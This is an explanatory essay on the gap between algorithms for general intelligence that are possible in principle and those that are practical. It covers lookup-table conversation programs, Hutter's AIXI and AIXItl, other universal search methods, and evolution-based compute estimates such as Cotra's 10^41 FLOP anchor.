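# Practical and merely possible algorithms for general intelligence: AIXI approximations, simulated evolution and the cost of computation

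## What "possible in principle" and "practical" mean for an algorithm

General intelligence is the ability to learn and act well across a very wide range of tasks, at least as wide as a human's, and an artificial system that has it is an AGI (artificial general intelligence). An algorithm for AGI is possible in principle if it would work given enough computation, even if it needs an unlimited amount or more than anyone could pay for. It is practical if a real developer could build and run it with the money, hardware, energy, data and time they have or could soon have. The two standard examples of algorithms that are possible in principle but not practical are AIXItl, a computable version of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, and a simulation of the evolution that produced human brains. Researchers disagree about what these algorithms imply for building an AGI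 or forecasting when one will arrive.

### A table of every conversation

A much simpler program shows how wide the gap can be. It uses a table that lists every conversation two people could have, up to some length, with a sensible next remark beside each. The program reads the conversation so far, finds the matching row and prints the reply. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) says that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched the idea in 1956. The philosopher Ned Block developed it in 1981 into an argument that good conversation does not prove intelligence. Philosophers still argue over whether he was right, but to ask how much computation the program would need, we only have to accept that its replies would be as good as those of whoever filled in the table.

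Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, counts the rows the table would need for only twenty remarks of ten words each, using the 850-word vocabulary of Basic English. A single ten-word remark can take 850^10 forms, or about 2 × 10^29. Each further remark multiplies the count by the same number, so twenty remarks give 850^200, or about 7.6 × 10^585. Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could store about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity could store information too. The number of rows exceeds the larger figure at the fifth remark.

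Most of those rows hold gibberish, but even a table limited to sensible English would not fit in the universe. Shieber calculates its size using Shannon's measurement that English carries about one bit of information per character, which already discounts the gibberish, and he makes the very generous assumption that the universe can hold 10^200 bits. The table exceeds that limit after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. If the universe could hold 10^1000 times as many bits, the conversation could reach about 800 words.

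McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, tries restricting what people may type: at most 500 characters a turn, nearly all of it from the 10,000 commonest words. That leaves some 3.3 × 10^367 possible inputs for one turn, and fifty turns multiply out to more than 10^18,000. (McDermott prints 10^17,500. At this size it hardly matters.)

He also considers obvious ways to shrink the table. Suppose somebody types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks what the name was. The table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program with a memory slot for the name needs only one. But a programmer who adds enough devices of this kind to noticeably reduce the figure of 10^18,000 no longer has a table. The result is a program that represents knowledge, parses sentences and keeps track of a topic, and writing such a program is ordinary AI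 research, so trimming the table does not avoid that research.

### From uncomputable to buildable

"Possible" covers several claims of very different strength. The weakest is that someone has defined exactly what the right output would be. For example, the right output is well defined for a checker that reads any program and reports whether that program will finish on every input. But Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can give the right answer in every case, or even settle on it eventually after revising its answer any number of times. The task is therefore uncomputable, as is Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI.

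A perfect file compressor, which would replace a file with the shortest program that prints it, measured in bits, does slightly better. The compressor can start with a program that quotes the file in full, run all shorter programs in parallel, one step of each in turn, and keep the shortest that has printed the file so far. At some point its best answer stops improving, but nobody can tell when, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print the file. Tasks like this one are computable only in the limit, meaning that an algorithm eventually reaches the right answer but without any indication that it is final.

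A task is computable if some program finishes with the right answer after finitely many steps, however many. For example, a delivery firm can find the shortest round by measuring every possible order of stops. Ten stops have about 3.6 million orders and thirty have about 2.7 × 10^32, but the method is correct for both. AIXItl and the conversation table are computable in this sense. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that people judge each other to be conscious after exchanging a finite amount of information, which he puts at up to 10^20 bits, so a finite table could cover every possible exchange. He concludes that if some fundamental obstacle keeps computers from passing for human, that obstacle is not computability.

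A task is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows slowly enough with the size of the problem, usually as a polynomial (n, n² and so on for a problem of size n). Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. Nobody has found a comparably fast way to recover the prime factors of a product, and much of the encryption on the internet relies on that. Aaronson argues that the difference between 10 seconds and 10^(10^10) seconds is so large that it amounts to a difference in kind, though he grants that philosophers can leave the difference between 10 and 20 seconds to engineers.

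Aaronson himself raises an obvious objection to equating polynomial time with efficiency. A program that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential, but it would be far faster than a polynomial program that takes n^10000 steps on any problem that anyone is likely to have. He answers that polynomial time has coincided with efficiency in practice so often that theorists became comfortable treating them as the same. That is a good reason to use the concept, but it doesn't justify treating it as a measure of how much computation an algorithm needs.

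Physical feasibility depends on how much computation a method needs and how much is available. Weather services divide the atmosphere into boxes and compute how the air in each will change. Making the boxes a tenth as wide in every direction requires a thousand times as many, and the time steps have to shrink as well, so the finer forecast takes about 10,000 times as much computation. That growth is polynomial, but a service that can only just finish tomorrow's forecast by this evening cannot run the finer one. Tractability is neither necessary nor sufficient for physical feasibility, since an intractable method may need little computation on a small case, such as the van with ten stops, and a tractable one may need far too much on a large case.

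Even a program that existing computers could run is no use to people who do not know how to write it. Phones can now pick out the cats in a photograph collection, and a home computer in 2000 could have run a modest version of the same program, slowly, if anyone had known how to write it. Aaronson relays a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program for human conversation may exist but take exponential resources to find. The conversation table has a similar problem. Even with unlimited storage, somebody would have to supply its 10^585 replies. Yudkowsky points out that the natural way to get them is to compute them from a working model of a human brain, which would make the table largely unnecessary.

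### Exponential growth and a large fixed cost

A program can take a long time to run because the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem, or because it needs a large fixed number of steps whatever the size. Suppose one method takes 2^n steps for a problem of size n, while another takes a trillion steps of preparation and almost none afterwards. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, their running times compare as follows.

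| Size of problem (n) | Time for 2^n steps | Time for a fixed 10^12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | a millionth of a second | 17 minutes |
| 20 | a thousandth of a second | 17 minutes |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 60 | 37 years | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 17 minutes |

On a computer a thousand times faster, the method with a fixed number of steps would finish in a second instead of 17 minutes. The exponential method would gain almost nothing. Since 2^10 is about a thousand, it could handle problems only ten larger in the same time, so in a day it could reach n = 56 instead of n = 46. Waiting for better hardware is therefore a sensible plan only for the first method.

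A fixed amount of computation can still be out of reach. For conversations of one set length, the table also has a fixed size, but that size is 10^585 rows. Anyone who says that the computation needed by an algorithm for general intelligence is "only a constant" still has to say how large the constant is.

### Learners, agents and two loops

Developers create the cat-spotting program by writing a learning algorithm, a program whose later behaviour depends on the data it has processed. The learning algorithm produces the rest of the cat-spotting program, so nobody writes the whole thing line by line.

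Researchers comparing all kinds of learners usually describe them as agents. At each step, an agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, then takes an action. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that the reward conveys the goal to a machine that may not be able to follow instructions, as food does for a rat in a maze. Legg and Hutter admit that a test then mixes up solving the task with finding out what the task is. Acting is also a broader problem than prediction. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) contrasts forecasting the movement of the planets, which the forecast doesn't affect, with playing chess, where each move changes what comes next.

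Learning divides computation between two loops. The outer loop searches for a learner or a model, and the inner loop is whatever the search finds, running or learning on its own. For example, if a programmer wants a good draughts player, the outer loop might create 1,000 candidate players, have each play 100 games of one second, and keep the best. The search takes 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, and the winner then takes one second per game. In evolution, natural selection is the outer loop and an animal's life, including everything it learns, is the inner loop. For a neural network, the outer loop is gradient descent, which trains the network by repeatedly changing each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the network's errors, and the inner loop is the trained network running.

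An inner loop that takes little computation is therefore poor evidence that the outer loop does too. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce it. Someone who has enough computing power to run the program, but does not already know how to write it, also needs enough for the outer loop before they can build it.

### Yardsticks

A FLOP, the common unit of computation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s measures speed. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI. In September 2026 it still listed Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, so the estimates are rough and newer models may well have used more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments about the cost of training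 to estimate a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

The supply of energy limits computation, and spending more money cannot raise it quickly. The largest data centre that Epoch lists has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 performs at most roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the site can do at most about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. At that speed it could repeat Grok 4's training in eight or nine days, though real runs fall well short of the chips' top speed. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 10^20 joules. Using all of it to run such chips would yield around 6 × 10^31 FLOP, enough for more than 100,000 training runs of Grok 4's size. The evolution anchor, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems since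 the first neurons, is about 10^41 FLOP, more than a billion times higher.

Lloyd derives the outermost limit from quantum mechanics, which limits the number of operations per second a system can perform in proportion to its energy. For all the matter in the observable universe since the big bang, the limit is roughly the square of the ratio of the universe's age to the Planck time (5.4 × 10^-44 seconds), or about 10^120 operations. These are elementary logic operations, and one FLOP takes hundreds or thousands of them, so the limit in FLOP is a few orders of magnitude lower. This correction makes little difference for an exhaustive search. There are more than 10^120 strings of 400 bits, the length of 50 characters of ordinary text, so trying every program of that length would exceed the limit even at one operation per program.

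Lloyd's limit is fixed, but what counts as practical changes over time. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which multiplies it by about 3,000 in five years. Epoch AI puts the growth in cost at 3.5 times a year. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025. In November 2010, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, China's Tianhe-1A, ran at about 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, the training run of Grok 4 would have taken about 6,000 years. The run was possible in principle in 2010 but impractical, and it became practical about fifteen years later.

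There are three competing views on the value of an algorithm that is not practical to run. The first is that an ideal agent shows researchers what to aim for even if nobody can run it, and the work is to scale it down. Legg gives this as a main reason for studying such models. The second is that evolution has already produced general intelligence, so the computation it used is an upper limit on how much AGI needs. The third is that intelligence means getting good results from limited resources, so an algorithm designed without regard to how much computation it needs leaves the actual problem unsolved.

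## The case for starting from an ideal agent: AIXI and AIXItl

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argues that AI researchers have not yet properly defined their problem, and he contrasts chess with driving to show this. With unlimited computing power, a program could easily find the best chess move by following every line of play to its end. That power would not be enough to show us how to write a program that drives a car, because good driving has no definition comparable to the rules for winning at chess. Hutter proposes to define the best possible agent first, ignoring how much computation it would need, and to work on its computing requirements afterwards.

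Ignoring computation time lets Hutter separate how much experience an agent needs from how much computation it needs. For example, an agent might have to read messages encrypted with RSA, a common method whose public key is the product of two large primes. The procedure for reading them is short (factor the key, then decrypt), so an ideal agent could learn it from very little information. But running it on a large key would take too long on any real computer. Hutter considers this task easy to learn but hard to compute, and he regards separating the two as one of the key insights of his theory.

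Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which AIXI extends, is also uncomputable, but researchers scaled it down to a practical method, the Minimum Description Length principle. This method prefers the statistical model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Hutter hopes AIXI can be scaled down in the same way. He and Shane Legg also based a measure of intelligence on AIXI, the reward an agent would collect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. If the measure is right, every practical agent is a better or worse approximation to AIXI, even if its designers didn't intend it to be one.

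### The action rule

In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. The last cycle it cares about is m. AIXI chooses its action by this rule, where the braces show what each operation ranges over:

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{eₖ} max{aₖ₊₁} Σ{eₖ₊₁} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = the sum of 2^(−length of q) over every program q that prints e₁…eₘ when it reads a₁…aₘ

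The second line is the Solomonoff prior, adapted to an agent that acts. Each program q is a possible environment that reads the agent's actions one by one and prints a percept after each. Its weight is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for every bit, so a program of 10 bits gets 1/1024 and every further bit halves the weight. A program drops out of the sum if it would have printed anything other than what the agent saw. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way and has no separate learning procedure.

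In the first line, rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward along one possible future. The rule takes the maximum over actions, because the agent chooses them, and a probability-weighted sum over percepts, because it doesn't control them. The maximums and sums follow the order in which actions and percepts occur, so the agent can plan to respond to what it finds out.

Suppose an agent has always pressed the left of two buttons and has received 1 point each time. Two programs fit this history. In the shorter program, the left button gives 1 point and the right gives none. In the other, which is three bits longer, the left gives 1 and the right gives 5. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so pressing right is worth 5/9 of a point on average, and with one press remaining AIXI presses left. With ten presses remaining, pressing left every time earns 10 points. Pressing right once and then sticking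 with the better button earns an average of 8/9 × 9 + 1/9 × 50, or about 13.6 points, so AIXI tries the right button without needing a separate rule for exploration.

The rule needs no information about the particular environment, but someone has to choose m. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, considers several choices and is not fully happy with any. Discounting distant rewards at a constant rate, for example, still amounts to choosing a horizon. He likes a horizon that grows with the agent's age, since people of age k seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead. But he dislikes building even that limit in from the start.

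The best evidence for AIXI concerns its predictions. Solomonoff proved that if some program generates the data, his predictor's total squared error over an infinite future is less than about 0.7 times the length of the shortest such program, plus a constant. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total stays below about 700 plus the constant however long the predictor runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Hutter extends the result to agents, but only for the sequence of actions the agent actually takes, so its predictions about actions it never tries can stay wrong forever.

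Hutter expects that AIXI also acts as well as possible, but he does not prove it. He gives an example of two environments to show that no agent can do well everywhere. In one, the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none forever, and in the other the two outcomes are swapped, so any first action fails completely in one of them. "Optimal" therefore has to mean something weaker. Hutter proves one weaker property, that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

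### How uncomputable AIXI is

The sum in the rule runs over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing the next percept, and no general method can identify them all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that no shortcut can compute AIXI's actions either. If a program could compute them, another program could use it as a subroutine and serve as an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and full reward forever once the agent does anything else. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its usual behaviour. The environment's program would still fit everything AIXI had seen, so it would keep a positive weight in the sum, and at some point deviating would have a higher expected reward than continuing. AIXI would then have to take an action that AIXI doesn't take, which is a contradiction.

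Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI's action was at least computable in the limit, like the output of the perfect file compressor. Leike and Hutter found it harder to compute than that, for two reasons. First, a program choosing between two actions of exactly equal value would have to establish that they are equal, which no finite number of matching digits can do. Second, Hutter had defined value for an agent with an infinite future by counting only rewards in histories that never end. An agent built to that definition would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an eternity without reward over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world.

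Both problems have remedies. If the agent may settle for an action within some small margin of the best, and if all rewards count whether or not the world later ends, then a program exists whose answers eventually settle on an acceptable action. Leike and Hutter consider this the minimum for an ideal agent, because an ideal that no ordinary computer can approach would be useless as a guide to research. AIXI with these changes meets their standard, but a developer who stops the program can't tell how good its current answer is, however long it has run.

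### AIXItl

The simplest way to make AIXI computable is to limit its sum to environments whose programs have at most l bits and answer within t steps. Hutter develops this version but dismisses it. It still has to consider every combination of actions and percepts up to the horizon, which for ten actions, ten percepts and ten cycles is 10^20 futures. It matches any agent that knows the environment and plans by the same brute force, but takes 2^l times as long. Hutter points out that in chess this would be no use even without the factor of 2^l, because a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

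AIXItl therefore searches through agents instead of environments. The candidates are programs that may plan in any way and may keep notes from one cycle to the next. In every cycle, each candidate prints an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl follows the candidate with the highest estimate, so a program that printed an enormous number every time would always win. To prevent this, Hutter admits only programs with a mathematical proof that their estimate never exceeds their true expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. Nobody can compute that true value, but a program can approach the best possible value from below, so provable estimates exist.

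1. Generate every string of P bits and check whether it is a valid proof, in some fixed logical system, that a particular program never overrates itself. Keep the programs for which it is.
2. Discard those longer than l bits.
3. Allow each remaining program t steps per cycle. If one has not answered by then, stop it and set its estimate for that cycle to zero.
4. Run all of them on the actual history so far.
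5. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.
6. Receive the next percept and go back to step 4.

A program whose true expected reward is 7 may print 5 but not 8. A program that always prints 0 passes the test trivially, but it has no influence as long as another program prints a higher number.

Hutter's theorem is that AIXItl's reward estimate in every situation is at least as high as that of any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof that fits in P bits. He calls AIXItl "effectively" at least as intelligent as all of these programs. The qualifier matters because the theorem ranks programs by the reward they can justify, which may differ from the reward they would earn. Suppose one program would earn 7 but can only justify an estimate of 3, while another would earn 5 and can justify all of it. AIXItl follows the second. A strong chess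 engine finds good moves without proving how much reward they will bring, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXItl would match it.

Hutter lists this limitation himself, though he doubts that good decisions can ever be made without any justification above a certain level of complexity. He adds that a good program may have no proof of P bits or fewer. Switching between programs is also a problem because the new one has to continue a strategy that another began, much as chess players find it hard to take over someone else's game halfway through.

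### The cost, worked out

AIXItl checks all the proofs once, before the first cycle, which takes on the order of P² · 2^P steps. Each cycle then takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. AIXItl is a very short program, and apart from the three limits it needs no tuning. Hutter says that a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments, and that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality will almost certainly be very difficult.

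The table gives the greatest lengths that different amounts of computation would cover, ignoring constant factors. It uses the earlier figures for Grok 4's training run, a year of the world's electricity and Lloyd's limit on the observable universe.

| Computation available | Longest program, one cycle, 1 operation each | Longest program, one cycle, a billion operations each | Longest proof in the set-up |
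|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 88 bits | 58 bits | 76 bits |
| 6 × 10^31 | 105 bits | 75 bits | 92 bits |
| 10^120 | 398 bits | 368 bits | 381 bits |

A developer who used as much computation as the largest known training run could try all programs of up to 88 bits (11 bytes) for a single decision, if each program ran for one operation. Computation at Lloyd's limit would raise the maximum length to about 50 bytes. Training computation grows fivefold each year, which adds 2.3 bits a year, or one byte every three and a half years.

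The last column shows the more serious problem. A proof about a program has to specify that program, so P is normally much larger than l, and Hutter expects the set-up to take far longer than all the cycles that follow. If the proofs were only ten times as long as the 88-bit programs, checking them would take about 10^271 steps.

### Could the program be short?

A good reply to these figures is that only a learning program has to fit into l bits, not a trained language model, which fills billions of bytes. AIXItl preserves each candidate's notes between cycles, so a short program could begin with no knowledge and become capable through experience, just as an outer loop can be far simpler than the inner loop it produces.

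In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, an undated mailing-list exchange on Hutter's website, two contributors disagree about how serious a problem the amount of computation is. One admires the theory but thinks AIXItl is a poor way to create an AGI because it must try every other program first. The other replies that, by their personal estimate, the exponent can be much smaller than most people believe, small enough for human-level AGI on silicon.

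It would have to be very small. A learner of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, and 2^8,000 is about 10^2,408. If computation kept growing fivefold a year, developers could run that many operations after about 3,400 years, but they would pass Lloyd's limit after about 134. Real learners are longer. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's llm.c, published in 2024, includes a version that trains a small language model in about a thousand lines of C, without a large software library. Even if every line could be compressed to ten bytes, the program would take 80,000 bits, and 2^80,000 is about 10^24,082.

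The learner's program might be shorter in a different programming language. If "train a neural network" were a single instruction, the learner might fit into a few bytes, and AIXItl would find it quickly. But then whoever designed the language would already have found the learner. Hutter similarly concedes that if AIXI were given special-purpose algorithms as its first input, it would be cheating to claim afterwards that AIXI contained none.

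The candidates also need time to learn. If a learner needs as much computation as Grok 4's training run to become intelligent, a developer with that much computation can try only one candidate. The reply brings the exponent down from trillions of bits to thousands, but the search would only become feasible at a few dozen bits, and at fewer still if each candidate has a lot to learn. Hutter isn't certain that a short learner would be enough either. He raises the possibility that evolution put a lot of hard-to-find information into human genes, and that without it a simple algorithm would improve too slowly.

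### Other universal algorithms

The same slowdown affects other algorithms designed to solve every problem about as fast as possible. Leonid Levin's search, from 1973, works on any problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If some program of l bits finds and checks the answer in s steps, Levin search needs at most about 2^l · s steps. The factor 2^l does not grow with the size of the problem, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant. If the program is 100 bits long and would take one second on its own, Levin search could take as much as 4 × 10^22 years.

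*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that avoids the multiplying factor. It spends part of its time searching for proofs that a program solves the given problem within a certain time, and part running the program with the best proven time so far. It takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus some extra terms, one of which is the time to find the proof. Hutter says it removes the factor 2^l but adds a constant that is "unfortunately even larger". A developer would need to do this extra work only once, like the fixed trillion steps of preparation in the earlier comparison, and could then solve problems of any size quickly. But for a proof of 1,000 bytes, the preparation is again on the order of 10^2408 steps.

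Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, starts with an ordinary program that already does something useful. In parallel, it searches for a proof that rewriting some part of its own code would increase its expected reward, and it makes the change only when it has the proof. It may rewrite the proof searcher too, so one rewrite could speed up all later searches. But the original searcher has to find the first proof, and until it does, the machine is no more intelligent than the program it started with. If the searcher enumerates proofs blindly and the shortest useful one has P bits, finding it may take around 2^P attempts.

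*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) presents UCAI, which sets no limit on the length of the programs it uses to model the environment. It writes them in a language where every program is certain to finish, so it needs no cut-off time. UCAI computes the value of each action one digit at a time and stops once the best action is clear, so in most cases it never reaches the long programs. An exact tie between actions would keep it comparing digits forever. Katayama prevents ties by changing each program's prior weight by a tiny random amount, which makes UCAI computable with probability 1.

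(His comparison needs some care. The limits that he attributes to AIXItl apply to models of the environment, as in Hutter's simpler version, whereas the final AIXItl limits the agents.)

UCAI improves on AIXI's place in the hierarchy of computability, since it finishes and its answer is final. It does much less to reduce the computation needed. Katayama says the time it saves by skipping programs is unpredictable, and he sets no upper limit on how long a decision may take. With a deadline, UCAI has to choose at random among the actions that still look equally good.

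### Bad universal priors

All of this assumes that AIXI would be worth approximating. A program's length depends on the language it is written in (formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine), so the Solomonoff prior does too. This is harmless for prediction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

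Leike and Hutter start from any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. They construct a language in which one particular environment gets nearly all the prior weight. As long as the agent presses left, this environment is indistinguishable from the usual mixture of all environments. If the agent ever presses right, it never receives any reward again. AIXI with this prior keeps pressing left unless the reward it expects from doing so falls almost to zero. Since it never presses right, it never gets evidence that doing so is safe, and the environment keeps its weight forever. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing.

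AIXI with one prior can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence when the measure uses a different prior. Conversely, any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some version of the measure. The weaker property that Hutter had proved for AIXI does not distinguish it from other agents, because Leike and Hutter show that every agent has it. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes any other behaviour.

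A defender can answer that these languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a language natural. Requiring that programs from an ordinary language need little translation does not solve the problem, because ten extra bits per program are enough to build a dogmatic prior that lets AIXI break away only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. The requirement also assumes that someone has already picked the ordinary language. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of language. AIXItl has the same weakness, since it admits programs according to their expected reward under the same prior.

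The underlying fault is that AIXI explores only when its prior makes exploring look worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, and mentions Thompson sampling as one remedy. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration and does approach the best achievable reward on average, whatever the language. To do this, it must take actions that it predicts will very probably be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by entering an inescapable trap, because the best achievable reward is then whatever the trap provides.

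## The case from evolution: what nature did sets an upper limit on the cost

The guarantee behind AIXItl is a theorem. Nobody has run such a search long enough to find an intelligent program. Evolution, by contrast, has already produced human beings, and it did so without a designer or a definition of intelligence. The argument from evolution turns this fact into a claim about cost:

1. An unguided process, natural selection among animals, produced human intelligence.
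2. A computer could in principle repeat that process.
3. So a developer could build general intelligence with at most the computation that evolution used.

Developers could in principle fall back on simulated evolution if they had no better method, but the conclusion is not a recommendation to do so, since a better method would need less computation. Early versions of the argument included no figure for the computation, and their proponents drew a bolder conclusion, that engineers would succeed fairly soon.

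### From birds and octopuses to a count of operations

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) argued that if something has evolved, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy objects could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. He added that intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses have large brains that evolved separately from those of vertebrates, and he described a film in which an octopus works out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl to reach the lobster inside.

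Moravec estimated how much computation a finished brain needs, starting with vision, not how much evolution had needed. The PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, took at least 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as filtering out a local average, to an image of a million pixels. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations a second, which makes it 1.6 million times faster. He thought the electronics industry could close a millionfold gap in ten years. Researchers could then try the brute-force methods they already knew but lacked the computing power to run.

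This estimate covers only the inner loop, not the search for it. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, makes a similar objection, that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers might already be fast enough if somebody programmed them well.

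In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the argument a more careful form. His first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. His second is that if evolution did this, people can produce AI before long, meaning within centuries. He concludes that they will do so unless a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention stops them. Evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

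Chalmers lists several objections to the argument from evolution. Evolution may have had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can copy, needed enormous luck, or gone through a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Someone who believes in miracles or extraordinary luck then has to reject the first premise, which is about what happened on Earth. This change does not answer the objection about a complex history, which concerns how much computation it would take to duplicate that history.

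Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two easily confused arguments. The first is that creating intelligence can't be extremely hard if a blind process did it, so engineers will probably manage it in their own way. This requires some confidence in engineers, which has to be based on evidence other than evolution, and anyone who has enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument. The second is that developers could run an evolutionary search on fast computers until it produces intelligence. They would need much less ingenuity but a great deal of computing power, which can at least be estimated.

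Shulman and Bostrom start from an estimate of about 10^19 insects. If each had the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. They then ask how fast a computer would have to be to simulate 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year. The answer depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs.

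| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron in real time | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons simulated together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neuron (Hodgkin–Huxley model) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

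Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. This is a speed, so the total number of operations for the year is about 30 million times higher. Their inputs reproduce the upper figure, but the lower one should be about 10^34 FLOPS.

The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, so the fastest machine would reach about 10^31 FLOP/s after a century, still a thousand times too slow for the least detailed models. They concluded that the second argument depends on how much computation a cleverer search could save, which they had no good way to estimate. Without that saving, one has to rely on the first argument, which doesn't include an estimate of the cost.

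### How Cotra gets 10^41 FLOP

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The evolution anchor is the largest of her six estimates.

1. Nearly all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared when animals split off from other complex organisms, about 6 × 10^8 years ago. That is roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.
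2. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a phylum of small worms, are alive at any time. She takes 10^21.
3. She assumes that each performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has some 7,500 connections between its neurons, so this allows slightly more than one operation per connection per second.
4. Multiplying the worms by their speed gives 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s for the whole population.
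5. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 FLOP.

Over the 600 million years in which brains evolved, nematodes probably performed far more computation than humans. On Cotra's figures, a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as a hundred billion nematodes, and the seven billion people alive when she wrote together performed 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But there have been billions of people for only a couple of centuries. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million, which would have produced less than 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. For most of the 600 million years there were no humans, while tiny animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are today.

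Cotra uses living nematodes, our distant cousins, as a stand-in for our ancestors. She assumes that the average ancestor of humans was about as simple as a nematode and belonged to a population of about the same size. Nobody can count those ancestral populations now, and the uncertainty about today's nematodes alone would put the total anywhere from 10^40 to 10^42 FLOP.

A bigger uncertainty is how much computation a neuron does. Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s would allow only one operation per second for each of Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons, which is the bottom of their range for computation per neuron. The two estimates agree within a factor of about three if very coarse models of neurons are good enough. If a simulation had to model each neuron as many compartments, Cotra's figure would be about ten orders of magnitude too low.

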